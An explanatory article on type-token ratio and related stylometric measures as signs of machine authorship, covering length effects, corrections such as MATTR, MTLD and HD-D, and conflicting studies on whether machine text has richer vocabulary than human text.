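# Type-token ratio and other stylometric signals as evidence of machine authorship

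## Types, tokens and what a reliable sign of machine authorship would have to do

Stylometry measures writing style using features of a text that can be expressed as numbers, such as the share of words that are "the" or the average sentence length. Scholars developed the method to settle who wrote anonymous and disputed works. Now that language models produce fluent prose, researchers also use it to ask whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, is among the simplest of these features.

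Each running word of a text is a token, and each distinct word is a type. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count 16 tokens and 14 types in a sentence about a picnic in which "the" occurs three times. The counts depend on whether "They" and "they" are treated as one type and whether a comma counts as a word, which the textbook says depends on the task. Two programs can therefore return different type-token ratios for the same page. Engineers also use "token" for the units of text that a language model processes and generates, which may be whole words or parts of words. In English, these units are mostly whole words.

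### From disputed authors to machine authors

*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) describes two standard tasks in stylometry. In attribution, the analyst picks the author of a text from a small pool of candidates. In verification, the analyst decides whether a single candidate wrote the text.

The classic case of authorship attribution is *The Federalist*, 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in New York newspapers in 1787 and 1788. Twelve of them were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. Sentence length did not help, since the two men's sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) compared the rates of single words instead. The best discriminator they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once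 in six thousand. They called words like "war" dangerous because their rates vary with the subject, and preferred function words (articles, prepositions and conjunctions), which writers need whatever the subject. They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve. The evidence was thinner for Nos. 55 and 56 because few of the distinguishing words occur in them, as Jeong and Rockova (2025) note in *From Small to Large Language Models*.

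As a precaution, in one of their two analyses, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted words using about half of the papers of known authorship, then tested the result on the other half. Variables that look best in the material used to pick them tend to do worse on new material. Mosteller and Wallace called this loss the regression effect and remarked that studies of this kind rarely guard against it. A list of "AI words" drawn from one model's output could also do worse on new text for this reason.

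Word counts still work well on these essays sixty years later. Jeong and Rockova found that the numerical representations of text that large language models compute separated Hamilton from Madison slightly less well than plain word counts, and much less well than counts of selected function words. The comparison used only 65 essays, so it is little evidence of how the methods would compare on larger problems.

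Deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text differs from attribution between two known authors because neither candidate is an individual. Mosteller and Wallace could study 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison and learn the habits of each man. "Human" covers every person who writes, including inexpert and non-native writers, and "machine" covers every generator, meaning the language model that produced a given text, including generators not yet released. For a feature to be a reliable sign of machine authorship, the difference it measures has to hold across both groups.

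### How a language model writes

A language model is a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws a random number and picks a word according to these probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred. It adds the word to the text and computes a fresh set of probabilities, in which "the" now stands at 0.77. Then it draws again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

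P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". After the opening above, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

A language model that had learned the probabilities of human writing perfectly, and drew from them faithfully, would produce texts whose counts matched those of human texts on average, and no feature could tell the two apart. Any trace of machine authorship therefore has to come from a departure from that ideal. The model may have learned the probabilities imperfectly, its developers may have changed them on purpose, or the program may alter them before drawing from them. One person's fondness for "upon" affects only that person's writing, while a generator's departure recurs across the texts it produces for everyone who uses it.

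Deliberate change seems to be the largest of these sources. Developers train a base model only to predict text. They train an instruction-tuned model further, on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers requests. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of the same models the same human-written openings from abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from the instruction-tuned models and 9.2% of those from the base models. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Anand and colleagues attribute the difference to the later training, which aims at a much narrower range of writing, the helpful and polished sort that raters prefer.

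The gap may be partly due to the detectors, if their makers built them mainly to catch chat assistants. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a different detector was right about base-model text 97.33% of the time. This was its lowest score among the eight model variants tested, and it reached 100% on some of the further-trained ones. The pattern is consistent with *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), in which the model closest to human style overall was a base model, Llama 3.1. Much of what people call AI style is therefore the style of assistants, and findings about assistants may not apply to base models, or vice versa.

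### Counting a text and scoring it with a second model

Researchers draw two kinds of signals from a text. They count some from the text alone, using only a word list and some arithmetic. The others require a separate language model to estimate how probable each word was.

These probabilities are usually summarised as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model was effectively choosing between at each step. If the scoring model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. For "all the" in the example above, it is (0.44 × 0.77)^(−1/2), or about 1.7, because both words were easy to predict. Low perplexity suggests machine writing, on the reasoning that generators favour probable words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) grants that methods of this family can perform well,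 but objects that they do not reveal which properties of the text set it apart.

The result also depends on which model does the scoring. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT, a more refined relative of perplexity, with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring models. It separated human text almost perfectly from the output of Llama 3.1 8B itself, but distinctly less well from that of the newer Gemma 4. Their own method, which counts 97 features of punctuation, spacing and formatting, did better on average across 17 generators. The comparison is not quite fair, because the counting method was trained on labelled examples from all 17 and Fast-DetectGPT needs none, but it does show that counting can compete. Counted signals, the subject here, also have the practical advantage that anyone can check them by recounting.

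### Four meanings of "reliable"

To call a feature a reliable sign of machine authorship can mean at least four things, and they are not equally hard to show.

The least demanding requirement is that human and machine texts differ on average. Cohen's d expresses this difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose human essays have an average type-token ratio of 0.50 and machine essays 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each group. Then d = (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.06 = 1. By convention that is a large effect, but if the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the human essays lie above the machine average. In Shan and colleagues' corpus of some 45,000 texts from people and eight models, machine text averaged one standard deviation higher than human text on word entropy (how evenly a text spreads its tokens over its types) and two higher on lexical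 diversity (how varied its vocabulary is).

Some published values of d mean something else. When Shan and colleagues compare texts before and after editing, they divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If an editing program lowers the scores of half the essays by 0.01 and the other half by 0.02, this paired d is 3 in size, although the edited and unedited groups overlap almost entirely. A large paired d shows that editing has a consistent effect, but not that anyone could identify an edited text without seeing the original.

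A stronger claim is that the difference keeps the same direction across models and genres. The useful measure here is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Suppose three machine texts score 0.58, 0.55 and 0.49, and three human texts score 0.52, 0.47 and 0.45. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the signal has reversed. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained to recognise Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUC of 0.301 on the output of a much older model, OPT-IML, which it rated as less machine-like than human writing.

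Studies disagree about whether machine text is more or less lexically diverse than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, found that almost all of those that measured lexical diversity reported it as lower in machine text. Shan and colleagues found the opposite. More than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5. Genre can affect stylistic measurements as much as the choice of model, and it affects them for human authors too. Suddaby and Ross left Percy Shelley's essays out of their profile of him because the essays differed so much from his novels that including them made attribution less accurate.

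A signal may also have to work when the text is produced in different ways. The same model writes differently under another prompt or another temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses the next token, and a person may revise the result afterwards. There is less evidence on this than the number of studies suggests, because only nine of the 44 in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used more than one prompt. When Mosteller and Wallace presented their findings in 1962, the magazine Time asked whether Hamilton might have written the disputed papers and Madison only edited them, striking out "upon". Models can now revise human text too. With the 14 features that Shan and colleagues used, the AUC was 0.97 for distinguishing human from machine-generated text, but 0.80 for distinguishing human from machine-edited text.

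The most demanding meaning of "reliable" is that errors are rare enough to justify a verdict on one text. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a test wrongly labels as machine-written. If a teacher runs 200 essays by students who used no AI and the test flags 10, the rate is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers that rate but misses more machine texts. Juola (2008), in *Authorship Attribution*, complained that "little is known about type or rate of errors" in stylometry. Zhang and colleagues, whose method had an average AUC of 0.983 across the 17 generators, say that it should never be the only evidence when the stakes are high.

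The table shows how well a difference in average scores separates machine text from human text, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cohen's d | AUC | Machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate | Machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |

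Real scores seldom follow this pattern exactly, but it is a fair guide. Shan and colleagues found a difference of about two standard deviations in lexical diversity, which would count as enormous in most of the social sciences. Yet someone who used that difference to judge single texts, and accepted one false accusation per hundred human writers, would miss more than six in ten machine texts.

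## How the type-token ratio is computed and why text length distorts it

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of types in a text, V, divided by the number of tokens, N. In notes on the website Covington Innovations, the linguist Michael Covington gives the example "A rose is a rose", which has five tokens and three types ("a", "rose" and "is"), so its TTR is 3/5, or 0.6. A text in which no word recurs has a TTR of 1, and every repetition lowers the figure. Covington calls TTR "a badly conceived statistic" because it depends on how long the text is.

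### Choices in counting

"A rose is a rose" has three types only if capitalization is ignored. A program that treats "A" and "a" as different types counts four and returns a ratio of 0.8. A program that ignores case but counts a final full stop as a token finds four types in six tokens, a ratio of 0.67.

In a longer text, counting punctuation lowers the ratio because the same few marks recur. Suppose a 250-word text has 141 types, for a TTR of 0.56, and contains 18 commas and 12 full stops. Including the punctuation gives 143 types in 280 tokens, and the TTR falls to 0.51. A writer who uses many commas would then appear to have a smaller vocabulary.

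Lemmatisation, which replaces each inflected form with its dictionary form, can have an effect of similar size. In an example from Bestgen's *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, the first 165 words of *Alice in Wonderland* contain 100 types, so the TTR is 0.61. If "is", "was" and "be" are counted as one type, as are "had" and "have", "get" and "getting", "do" and "did", "think" and "thought", and "made" and "making", 93 types remain and the TTR falls to 0.56. The choice matters more in languages with more inflection, and Treffers-Daller's *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French* stresses careful lemmatisation for that reason.

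Two programs can also give different results for the same text without the user noticing, because many split the text into words again by their own rules, changing some tokens and deleting others. Before comparing three programs on the *Alice* passage, Bestgen replaced every word with a common noun that all three would treat the same way, so that "Alice" became "art" and "the" became "two".

Durward and Thomson (2024), in *Evaluating Vocabulary Usage in LLMs*, convert text to lower case, remove punctuation and do not lemmatise. Other choices are defensible, as long as human and machine texts get the same treatment. Even then, if the human essays in a study have curly apostrophes and the machine essays have straight ones, a tokeniser that splits "don't" at only one kind of apostrophe will produce a difference in TTR unrelated to vocabulary.

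### Heaps' law and the effect of length

The longer a text gets, the more likely it is that the next word has already appeared. The first 16 words of the *Alice* passage are all different, so their TTR is 1. The TTR falls to 0.76 after 50 words, 0.66 after 100 and 0.61 after 165, although Lewis Carroll's style doesn't change. Much longer texts have far lower TTRs. Sketch Engine's *Type/token ratio (TTR)*, a help page for its text-analysis software, lists a TTR of 69% for a Wikipedia paragraph of 77 words, 44% for a Wikipedia page of 660 words, 10% for a book of 66,022 words and 0.11% for a collection of 60 billion words.

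Heaps' law describes this growth of vocabulary approximately:

V = K·N^β

K and β are positive constants estimated from the text or collection, and β is below 1, so vocabulary grows more slowly than length. The law carries the name of Harold Stanley Heaps, who described it in 1978, but Guiraud and Herdan had reported the pattern earlier, as *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) points out. Dividing both sides by N gives the type-token ratio:

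TTR = K·N^(β−1)

For a writer with K = 1.7 and β = 0.8, the formula gives 141 types and a TTR of 0.56 at 250 words, and 427 types and a TTR of 0.43 at 1,000 words. Each doubling of length lowers the ratio by about 13%. These values of K and β are realistic for short texts. With them, the formula predicts 55 types for Sketch Engine's Wikipedia paragraph and 306 for its Wikipedia page, close to the actual counts of 53 and 293.

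This effect is large enough to seriously distort comparisons of human and machine text. Suppose that TTR has a standard deviation of 0.06 among texts of the same length, as in the earlier example of Cohen's d. TTR would then differ by 2.3 standard deviations between 250-word machine essays and 1,000-word human essays, even if both groups used words in exactly the same way. Durward and Thomson found that models often return texts much shorter than human ones, so they kept only texts of 400 to 500 tokens. Their GPT-3.5 news articles still averaged 428 tokens against 449 for the human ones, but by the formula above, that gap changes TTR by only about 1%.

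Heaps' law constants that fit a large collection of texts cannot be used to correct for length in a single short text, because the constants vary with the material and with the range of lengths. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan, 2023) gives the usual range for collections of English text as 0.4 to 0.6 for β and 10 to 100 for K. With K = 10 and β = 0.6, a 250-word essay would contain 275 different words, which is impossible.

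The constants can also differ between people and models. Lai and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, an early family of open language models, the first five words of each of 500,000 biomedical abstracts and had it write the rest. The human abstracts had a β of 0.64. The smallest GPT-Neo model had a β of 0.79, and the two larger ones had 0.73 and 0.72. The excess came from words that occurred only once in the whole collection. The smallest model produced 1.48 million of these, compared with 0.42 million in the human abstracts, and many were not recognisable words. A high count of types can therefore reflect errors as well as a rich vocabulary. GPT-Neo is far behind current models, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

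When two sources have different constants, their curves can cross. If the fits hold at smaller sizes, the human abstracts contain more types than the smallest model's text in samples below roughly 220,000 words, and fewer in larger samples. Matching the lengths removes the confound, but if the curves cross, which source looks more diverse still depends on the length chosen.

Topic also affects TTR. A simple model of vocabulary growth treats a text as words drawn at random from an urn, and it predicts too many types in, for example, the first half of a text. Baayen (1996), in *The Effects of Lexical Specialization on the Growth Curve of the Vocabulary*, explains that this happens because key words cluster where their topic comes up, not because grammar rules out sequences such as "the the". Sampson (2002), reviewing Baayen's book *Word Frequency Distributions*, describes a test in which putting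 the sentences of *Alice in Wonderland* in random order, with each sentence intact, removes the overestimate. An excerpt's TTR therefore depends partly on where the analyst cuts it and how many topics it includes.

### The main corrections

Scholars have proposed many measures of lexical diversity meant to be independent of text length. The table gives the main ones and their values for the 165-word *Alice* passage. In the formulas, fᵢ is the number of times type i occurs, n is the length of a window or sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bestgen reports the first six values, and the last two can be calculated from the same word counts.

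| Measure | Formula or procedure | *Alice* passage | A more diverse text scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | V / N | 0.606 | higher |
| Root TTR (Guiraud) | V / √N | 7.79 | higher |
| Maas | (log N − log V) / (log N)² | 0.044 | lower |
| MATTR | mean TTR of all runs of n consecutive tokens, with n = 50 | 0.799 | higher |
| MTLD | mean number of tokens before TTR falls below 0.72 | 77.8 | higher |
| HD-D | (1/n) × Σ [1 − C(N − fᵢ, n) / C(N, n)], with n = 42 | 0.828 | higher |
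| Simpson's index | Σ fᵢ(fᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1)) | 0.011 | lower |
| Yule's K | 10,000 × (Σ fᵢ² − N) / N² | 109 | lower |

Root TTR divides the number of distinct words by the square root of the text length, so it penalises long texts less than TTR does. Under Heaps' law it equals K·N^(β−0.5), which is constant only if β is 0.5. For the writer with β = 0.8, it rises from 8.9 at 250 words to 13.5 at 1,000, so it overcorrects. If the machine texts in a study are shorter than the human ones, TTR makes the machine vocabulary look richer and root TTR makes it look poorer, so two teams could report opposite results from the same texts.

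The Maas index uses logarithms and changes much less, from 0.0433 to 0.0411 for the same writer, but the drift still matters because the differences between texts are also small on this scale. The result also depends on the program. For the *Alice* passage, one program that Bestgen tried returned 0.0442 and two others returned 0.1386. Bestgen explains that some programs report the square root of the formula above, but this accounts for the gap only if the two programs also use natural logarithms instead of base 10.

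#### MATTR, worked on eight words

The moving-average type-token ratio compares stretches of equal length. Covington and McFall (2010), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, proposed it as a replacement for TTR, which they called "time-honoured but unsatisfactory". The White Rabbit's "Oh dear! Oh dear! I shall be late!" has eight tokens and six types, so its TTR is 0.75. With a window of four tokens, the first window is "oh dear oh dear", with a TTR of 2/4. Moving along by one word gives "dear oh dear I", with 3/4. The remaining three windows contain no repetition and score 1. MATTR is the mean of the five values:

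(0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.85

Real analyses use longer windows. Research on language learning usually uses 50 tokens, while the *MATTR* function in koRpus, a package for the statistics software R, uses 100 by default. With the constants used above, the expected TTR falls from 0.78 for 50 words to 0.68 for 100, so a MATTR score published without its window length is hard to interpret.

A short window also misses distant repetition, so MATTR does not fall if an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction. Words near the two ends of a text count for less because fewer windows include them. In a 250-word essay with a window of 50, 98 words, or 39% of the text, have less than full weight. Bestgen (2025), in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, illustrates the effect with a sequence of ten tokens in which one word occurs once and another nine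 times. With a window of four, MATTR is 0.286 if the unique word comes first and 0.393 if it is in the middle. For this reason, Bestgen recommends the measure for tracking changes within a fairly long text but questions its use as an overall score.

#### MTLD, worked on the *Alice* passage

MTLD instead fixes the ratio and measures how much text it takes to reach it. The program starts at the beginning of the text and extends a segment word by word until its TTR falls below 0.72, then starts a new segment. Each segment has at least ten tokens.

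In the *Alice* passage, the first 56 words contain 40 types, and this is the first point at which the ratio (0.714) is below 0.72. The next segment runs for 95 words. Fourteen words are then left over, and one of them is a repetition, so their TTR is 13/14, or 0.929. The program counts this remainder as a fraction of a segment, according to how far the TTR has fallen from 1 towards 0.72:

(1 − 0.929) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.255

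That makes 2.255 segments in 165 words, or 73.2 words per segment. The program then repeats the procedure backwards through the text. This time the segments are 103 and 49 words long, and the remaining 13 words contain no repetition, so they count as zero segments. The result is 165 / 2, or 82.5 words per segment. MTLD is the mean of the two results, 77.8.

The scores of 73.2 and 82.5 differ only because the text was read in opposite directions, which shows roughly how noisy the measure is for short texts. Most of this noise comes from the words left over after the last complete segment. It is greatest for very diverse texts, because they have few complete segments.

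McCarthy and Jarvis compared MTLD with TTR, Maas, Yule's K, HD-D and another index in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010). According to Bestgen, they considered MTLD thresholds from 0.66 to 0.75 acceptable. Most later work uses 0.72, as *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) does.

#### HD-D, Simpson's index and Yule's K

HD-D is the average TTR expected from 42 tokens drawn at random from the text. It can be calculated without drawing any samples, using a formula for the exact chance that each type appears at least once. In the 165-token *Alice* passage, "the" occurs nine times and has a 93% chance of appearing in the sample. A word that occurs once has a chance of 42/165, or 25%. Adding these chances for all 100 types gives 34.8 expected types, and dividing by 42 gives an HD-D of 0.828. HD-D weights every token in the text equally but does not account for word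 order.

Simpson's index is the probability that two tokens drawn at random are the same word. Yule's K is almost the same quantity multiplied by 10,000. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) gives a formula for K equivalent to the one in the table. Both measures depend mostly on common words. In the *Alice* passage, "the" alone accounts for about a quarter of K, while the 71 words that occur once add nothing to it. Both therefore measure repetition, especially of function words, more than breadth of vocabulary.

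Simpson's index has the same expected value at any sample size if the draw is random and the first token is left out before the second is drawn. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* defines the index with replacement, so a token can match itself. This adds about 1/N to the score, which makes short texts look more repetitive than they are. For the *Alice* passage, the index rises from 0.011 to 0.017, while for a text of several thousand words the addition would be negligible.

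### Which corrections hold up

It is hard to test whether a measure depends on length, because a longer text also has different content. Bestgen's preferred test avoids this problem by comparing the full text with versions that keep one token, chosen at random, from every two, three or four, so that each version still covers the text from beginning to end. Bestgen applied this and three other tests to two sets of essays by learners of English, 188 cut to 240 tokens and 223 cut to 400.

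In Bestgen's tests, text length badly distorted TTR, root TTR and Maas, while HD-D was almost perfectly stable. MATTR and MTLD had no consistent bias, although the ranking of individual texts changed as the length varied. The results were the same for a third set of texts, which were spoken monologues. Bestgen did not test Yule's K or Simpson's index.

The result for HD-D contradicts McCarthy and Jarvis, who argued in 2007 that it depends on length. They computed it for the first 50 words of 141 texts, then for progressively longer openings up to 200 words, and found that it tended to rise from about 100 words. Bestgen replies that each longer opening contains new material, so the rise may reflect a real change in how varied the writing is. In Bestgen's own essays the average showed the same pattern, but the scores of some texts rose while those of others fell, which a general effect of length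 would not explain. Bestgen's argument is stronger, although the thinning test favours HD-D somewhat because HD-D assumes random sampling.

Measures that equalise text length still depend on the choice of window, sample size or threshold, and changing that setting can change how texts rank. One text can be more diverse than another with a short window and less diverse with a long one. A small HD-D sample mainly reflects common words, and a large one gives more weight to rare words. In one set of essays, the correlation between MTLD and the grade for quality ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 depending on the threshold. Bestgen thinks the effect on most conclusions is limited, but suggests computing HD-D at several sample sizes to check. Studies of machine text could do the same with little extra work.

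Not all such studies use the better measures. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), on detecting machine-written Hindi, still reports plain TTR, with a warning about texts of substantially different lengths. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) uses MATTR because it does not depend on text length. Plain TTR is acceptable if all the texts have nearly the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a reported difference in TTR or root TTR is weak evidence about vocabulary until someone repeats the comparison at equal length.

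### Vocabulary richness as a marker of human authors

Literary scholars hoped for decades that the richness of a writer's vocabulary could identify them. G. U. Yule, who published *The Statistical Study of Literary Vocabulary* in 1944, was the first statistician to study word frequency distributions, according to Baayen's *The randomness assumption in word frequency statistics*. In the 1960s Gustav Herdan argued that the logarithm of the number of types divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens was a constant that could identify a writer. Baayen's *Word Frequency Distributions* (2001) tested Herdan's ratio and several rival measures and found that all of them varied with sample length.

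Sampson's review repeats an example from Baayen's book that shows how easily text length can mislead. *Through the Looking-Glass* has a slightly lower TTR than *Alice in Wonderland* (0.099 against 0.100), but it is also longer (29,028 words against 26,505). Its first 26,505 words alone have a TTR of 0.103, higher than *Alice*'s. With more careful statistics, Baayen found that *Through the Looking-Glass* has the richer vocabulary, though the difference is marginally significant.

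Even with a perfect correction for length, it would still be unclear what the type-token ratio reveals about a writer. *Measuring Lexical Style and Competence* counts types and tokens in samples of text by thirteen authors and plots one against the other for eight of the texts. Hemingway's story "Big Two-Hearted River" and a summary of *Macbeth* in Basic English, a simplified language with a core list of 850 words, follow nearly the same curve at first. Hemingway knew far more than 850 words and chose to repeat himself. Vocabulary measures describe a writer's word use in one text, which changes with the subject, audience and intended effect.

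Baayen therefore drew a curve for each book instead of using a single number, to allow for the way its measurements change as the text goes on. Curves for works by the same author were sometimes close together, as with two novels by Henry James, and with the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles, which tradition assigns to the same author. But the curves for H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* and *The Invisible Man* were some way apart, and those for Jack London's *The Sea Wolf* and *The Call of the Wild* coincided between them. Each Wells novel was therefore closer to London's novels than to the other Wells novel, so relying on the curves would suggest the wrong author.

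In large groups of texts, vocabulary richness is of little use for attribution because it varies so much within one author's work and overlaps so much between authors. The rates of particular function words, which Mosteller and Wallace used for *The Federalist*, have a far better record. Lexical diversity might still expose a machine, since a generator could differ from people in general even if people do not differ reliably from each other. But human scores vary widely, even among skilled novelists writing in the same language at about the same time, so a machine text's score is weak evidence of who wrote it unless it falls outside the human range.

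## Whether machine text has a richer or a poorer vocabulary than human text

Researchers disagree about whether machine or human text has the more varied vocabulary. Almost all the studies of lexical diversity in the 2025 survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc found it lower in machine text, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 found it higher, as did Shan and colleagues. If machine text is more varied, a test that treats repetitive vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship will miss machine essays and flag people who write plainly.

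The survey's consensus also rests on fewer studies than the total of 44 suggests. Terčon and Dobrovoljc name seven that found lower diversity in machine text and one more that found fewer distinct words. Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025) and Zindela (2023) found higher diversity, although Zindela found less variety among function words. Five of the seven studies that found lower diversity appeared in 2023, so they tested models from that year or earlier.

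### 120 machine essays and 240 human ones

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, asked people and models for essays of at least 250 words on whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects or to specialise in one, a question from an English proficiency test. ChatGPT-3.5, 4, 4.5 and o4 mini each wrote 30 essays at their default temperature. The 240 human writers came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They formed eight groups of 30, divided by education (high school, bachelor's, master's or doctorate) and by whether English was their first language.

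Kendro and colleagues lemmatised the essays, then measured six dimensions of diversity. The last column of the table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d, calculated from the study's test statistics.

| Dimension | What it measures | Machine mean (SD) | Human mean (SD) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | words in the essay | 465.5 (88.5) | 273.0 (33.3) | 3.3 |
| Abundance | distinct words in the essay | 249.3 (49.4) | 131.0 (20.0) | 3.6 |
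| Variety-repetition | MATTR, as distinct words per 50 | 42.99 (1.75) | 38.49 (1.89) | 2.4 |
| Evenness | how evenly tokens spread over types | 0.98 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.01) | 1.9 |
| Disparity | mean number of words sharing a meaning | 1.04 (0.01) | 1.03 (0.01) | 0.8 |
| Dispersion | repetitions within 20 words (lower is more diverse) | 6.87 (1.98) | 16.39 (4.14) | 2.7 |

The MATTR scores correspond to ratios of 0.86 for the machine essays and 0.77 for the human ones. The pooled standard deviation is 1.84, which gives

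d = (42.99 − 38.49) / 1.84 ≈ 2.4

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(4.50 / √(1.75² + 1.89²)) = Φ(1.75) ≈ 0.96

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. By the standards of a single counted feature, this is a very strong result.

Vocabulary richness depends heavily on the model, however. Average MATTR was 41.28 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 41.52 for ChatGPT-4, but 44.18 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 44.97 for o4 mini. If the human scores followed a bell curve, about 1% of the human essays would score above 42.9. A test that flagged every essay above that score would catch nearly all the o4 mini essays and about 94% of those from ChatGPT-4.5, but fewer than 2% of those from ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

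The human groups, by contrast, hardly differed. Their average MATTR ranged from 38.31 to 38.73, and neither education nor first language made a significant difference on any dimension. Kendro and colleagues also trained classifiers on the four dimensions that do not depend on text length. One classifier correctly labeled 70 of 72 test essays as human or machine, mistaking one human essay for machine text and one machine essay for human text. Only 46 of the test essays were human, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from near zero to more than 10%. Classifiers trained to identify a human writer's education or first language did no better than chance.

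These results all come from one essay question and one company's models. The human writers received a flat fee and wrote little more than the minimum. Kendro and colleagues suggest that the participants may have hurried, which could have made their vocabulary less varied.

The machine essays were also 70% longer, but this probably did not produce the difference in MATTR, which compares stretches of 50 words. Even plain TTR would be higher for the machine essays despite their length, since dividing average distinct words by average words gives 0.54 for them and 0.48 for the human essays. No correction can show what participants would have written with more time and at greater length.

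*Lexical diversity in human- and LLM-generated text*, a conference abstract on an earlier experiment of the same design, covered Claude, Bard and two ChatGPT models. In its preliminary results, machine texts differed from human texts and varied less among themselves. The later essays fit this pattern, with a standard deviation of MATTR between 0.57 and 0.81 within each model and between 1.57 and 2.09 within each human group.

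### Three benchmarks and three directions

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports average TTRs for three benchmarks (collections of labelled texts for testing detectors).

| Benchmark | Genres | Generators | Average words, human / machine | TTR, human | TTR, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | essays, news, fiction | GPT-4o and models from contest participants | 695 / 575 | 0.555 | 0.590 |
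| COLING | peer reviews, student essays, scientific papers, news and others | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen-2, Claude and others | 260 / 238 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Ghostbuster | student essays, creative writing, news | GPT-3.5 and Claude | 587 / 476 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

The type-token ratio (TTR) of machine text is higher than that of human text in PAN, lower in COLING and equal in Ghostbuster. A threshold set on PAN would therefore treat a high ratio as a sign of machine authorship, when in COLING it is a sign of human authorship. The differences are also small. If TTR had a standard deviation of 0.06 within each group, as in the earlier example, Cohen's d would be about 0.6 for PAN and 0.3 for COLING.

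### How much of the disagreement is text length

In all three benchmarks, the machine texts are 9% to 19% shorter than the human texts, which raises their TTR. Heaps' law with β = 0.8, the value used earlier for short English texts, gives a rough correction for length. At the average human length, the machine ratios would be about 0.57 in PAN, 0.60 in COLING and 0.47 in Ghostbuster. In PAN, the machine ratio would still be higher than the human ratio, but only by about 0.01. In COLING, the gap below the human ratio would grow to 0.03, and in Ghostbuster, where the two ratios were equal, the machine ratio would be 0.02 lower.

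Correcting for average length is not enough if one group's lengths vary more than the other's. If a person writes one text of 100 words and another of 500, and a model writes two of 300, both average 300 words per text. If both also follow the same Heaps curve (K = 1.7 and β = 0.8), the person's TTRs are 0.68 and 0.49, which average 0.58, while the model's are both 0.54. The person appears to have the richer vocabulary only because TTR falls fastest at the start of a text, so the short text's TTR is further above 0.54 than the long text's is below it.

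This may be affecting the benchmarks. Pudasaini and colleagues also report the average number of distinct words per text. Dividing that figure by the average number of words per text gives long texts more weight. For COLING, the result is 0.42 for human text and 0.44 for machine text, which reverses the direction of the difference. For Ghostbuster, the previously tied ratios become 0.37 for human text and 0.40 for machine text. These data do not support a claim that either group has the richer vocabulary, because the choice of average changes which one has the higher ratio.

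### Hindi and other languages

The gap looks much larger in Hindi. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, human texts have an average TTR of 0.84, while all eight generators, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages, score between 0.40 and 0.60. But the human texts average 29 words, roughly one sentence, while the machine texts average between 115 and 773 words, depending on the generator. The benchmark set a minimum of about 1,000 characters for machine text, while the average human text has 171.

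The same English constants predict a TTR of 0.87 at 29 words, 0.66 at 115 and 0.45 at 773. Hindi will have somewhat different constants, but length could account for most of the gap. Llama and Mistral, the two generators with the longest texts, score slightly above their predicted TTR. The other six score below theirs, Gemma by the most.

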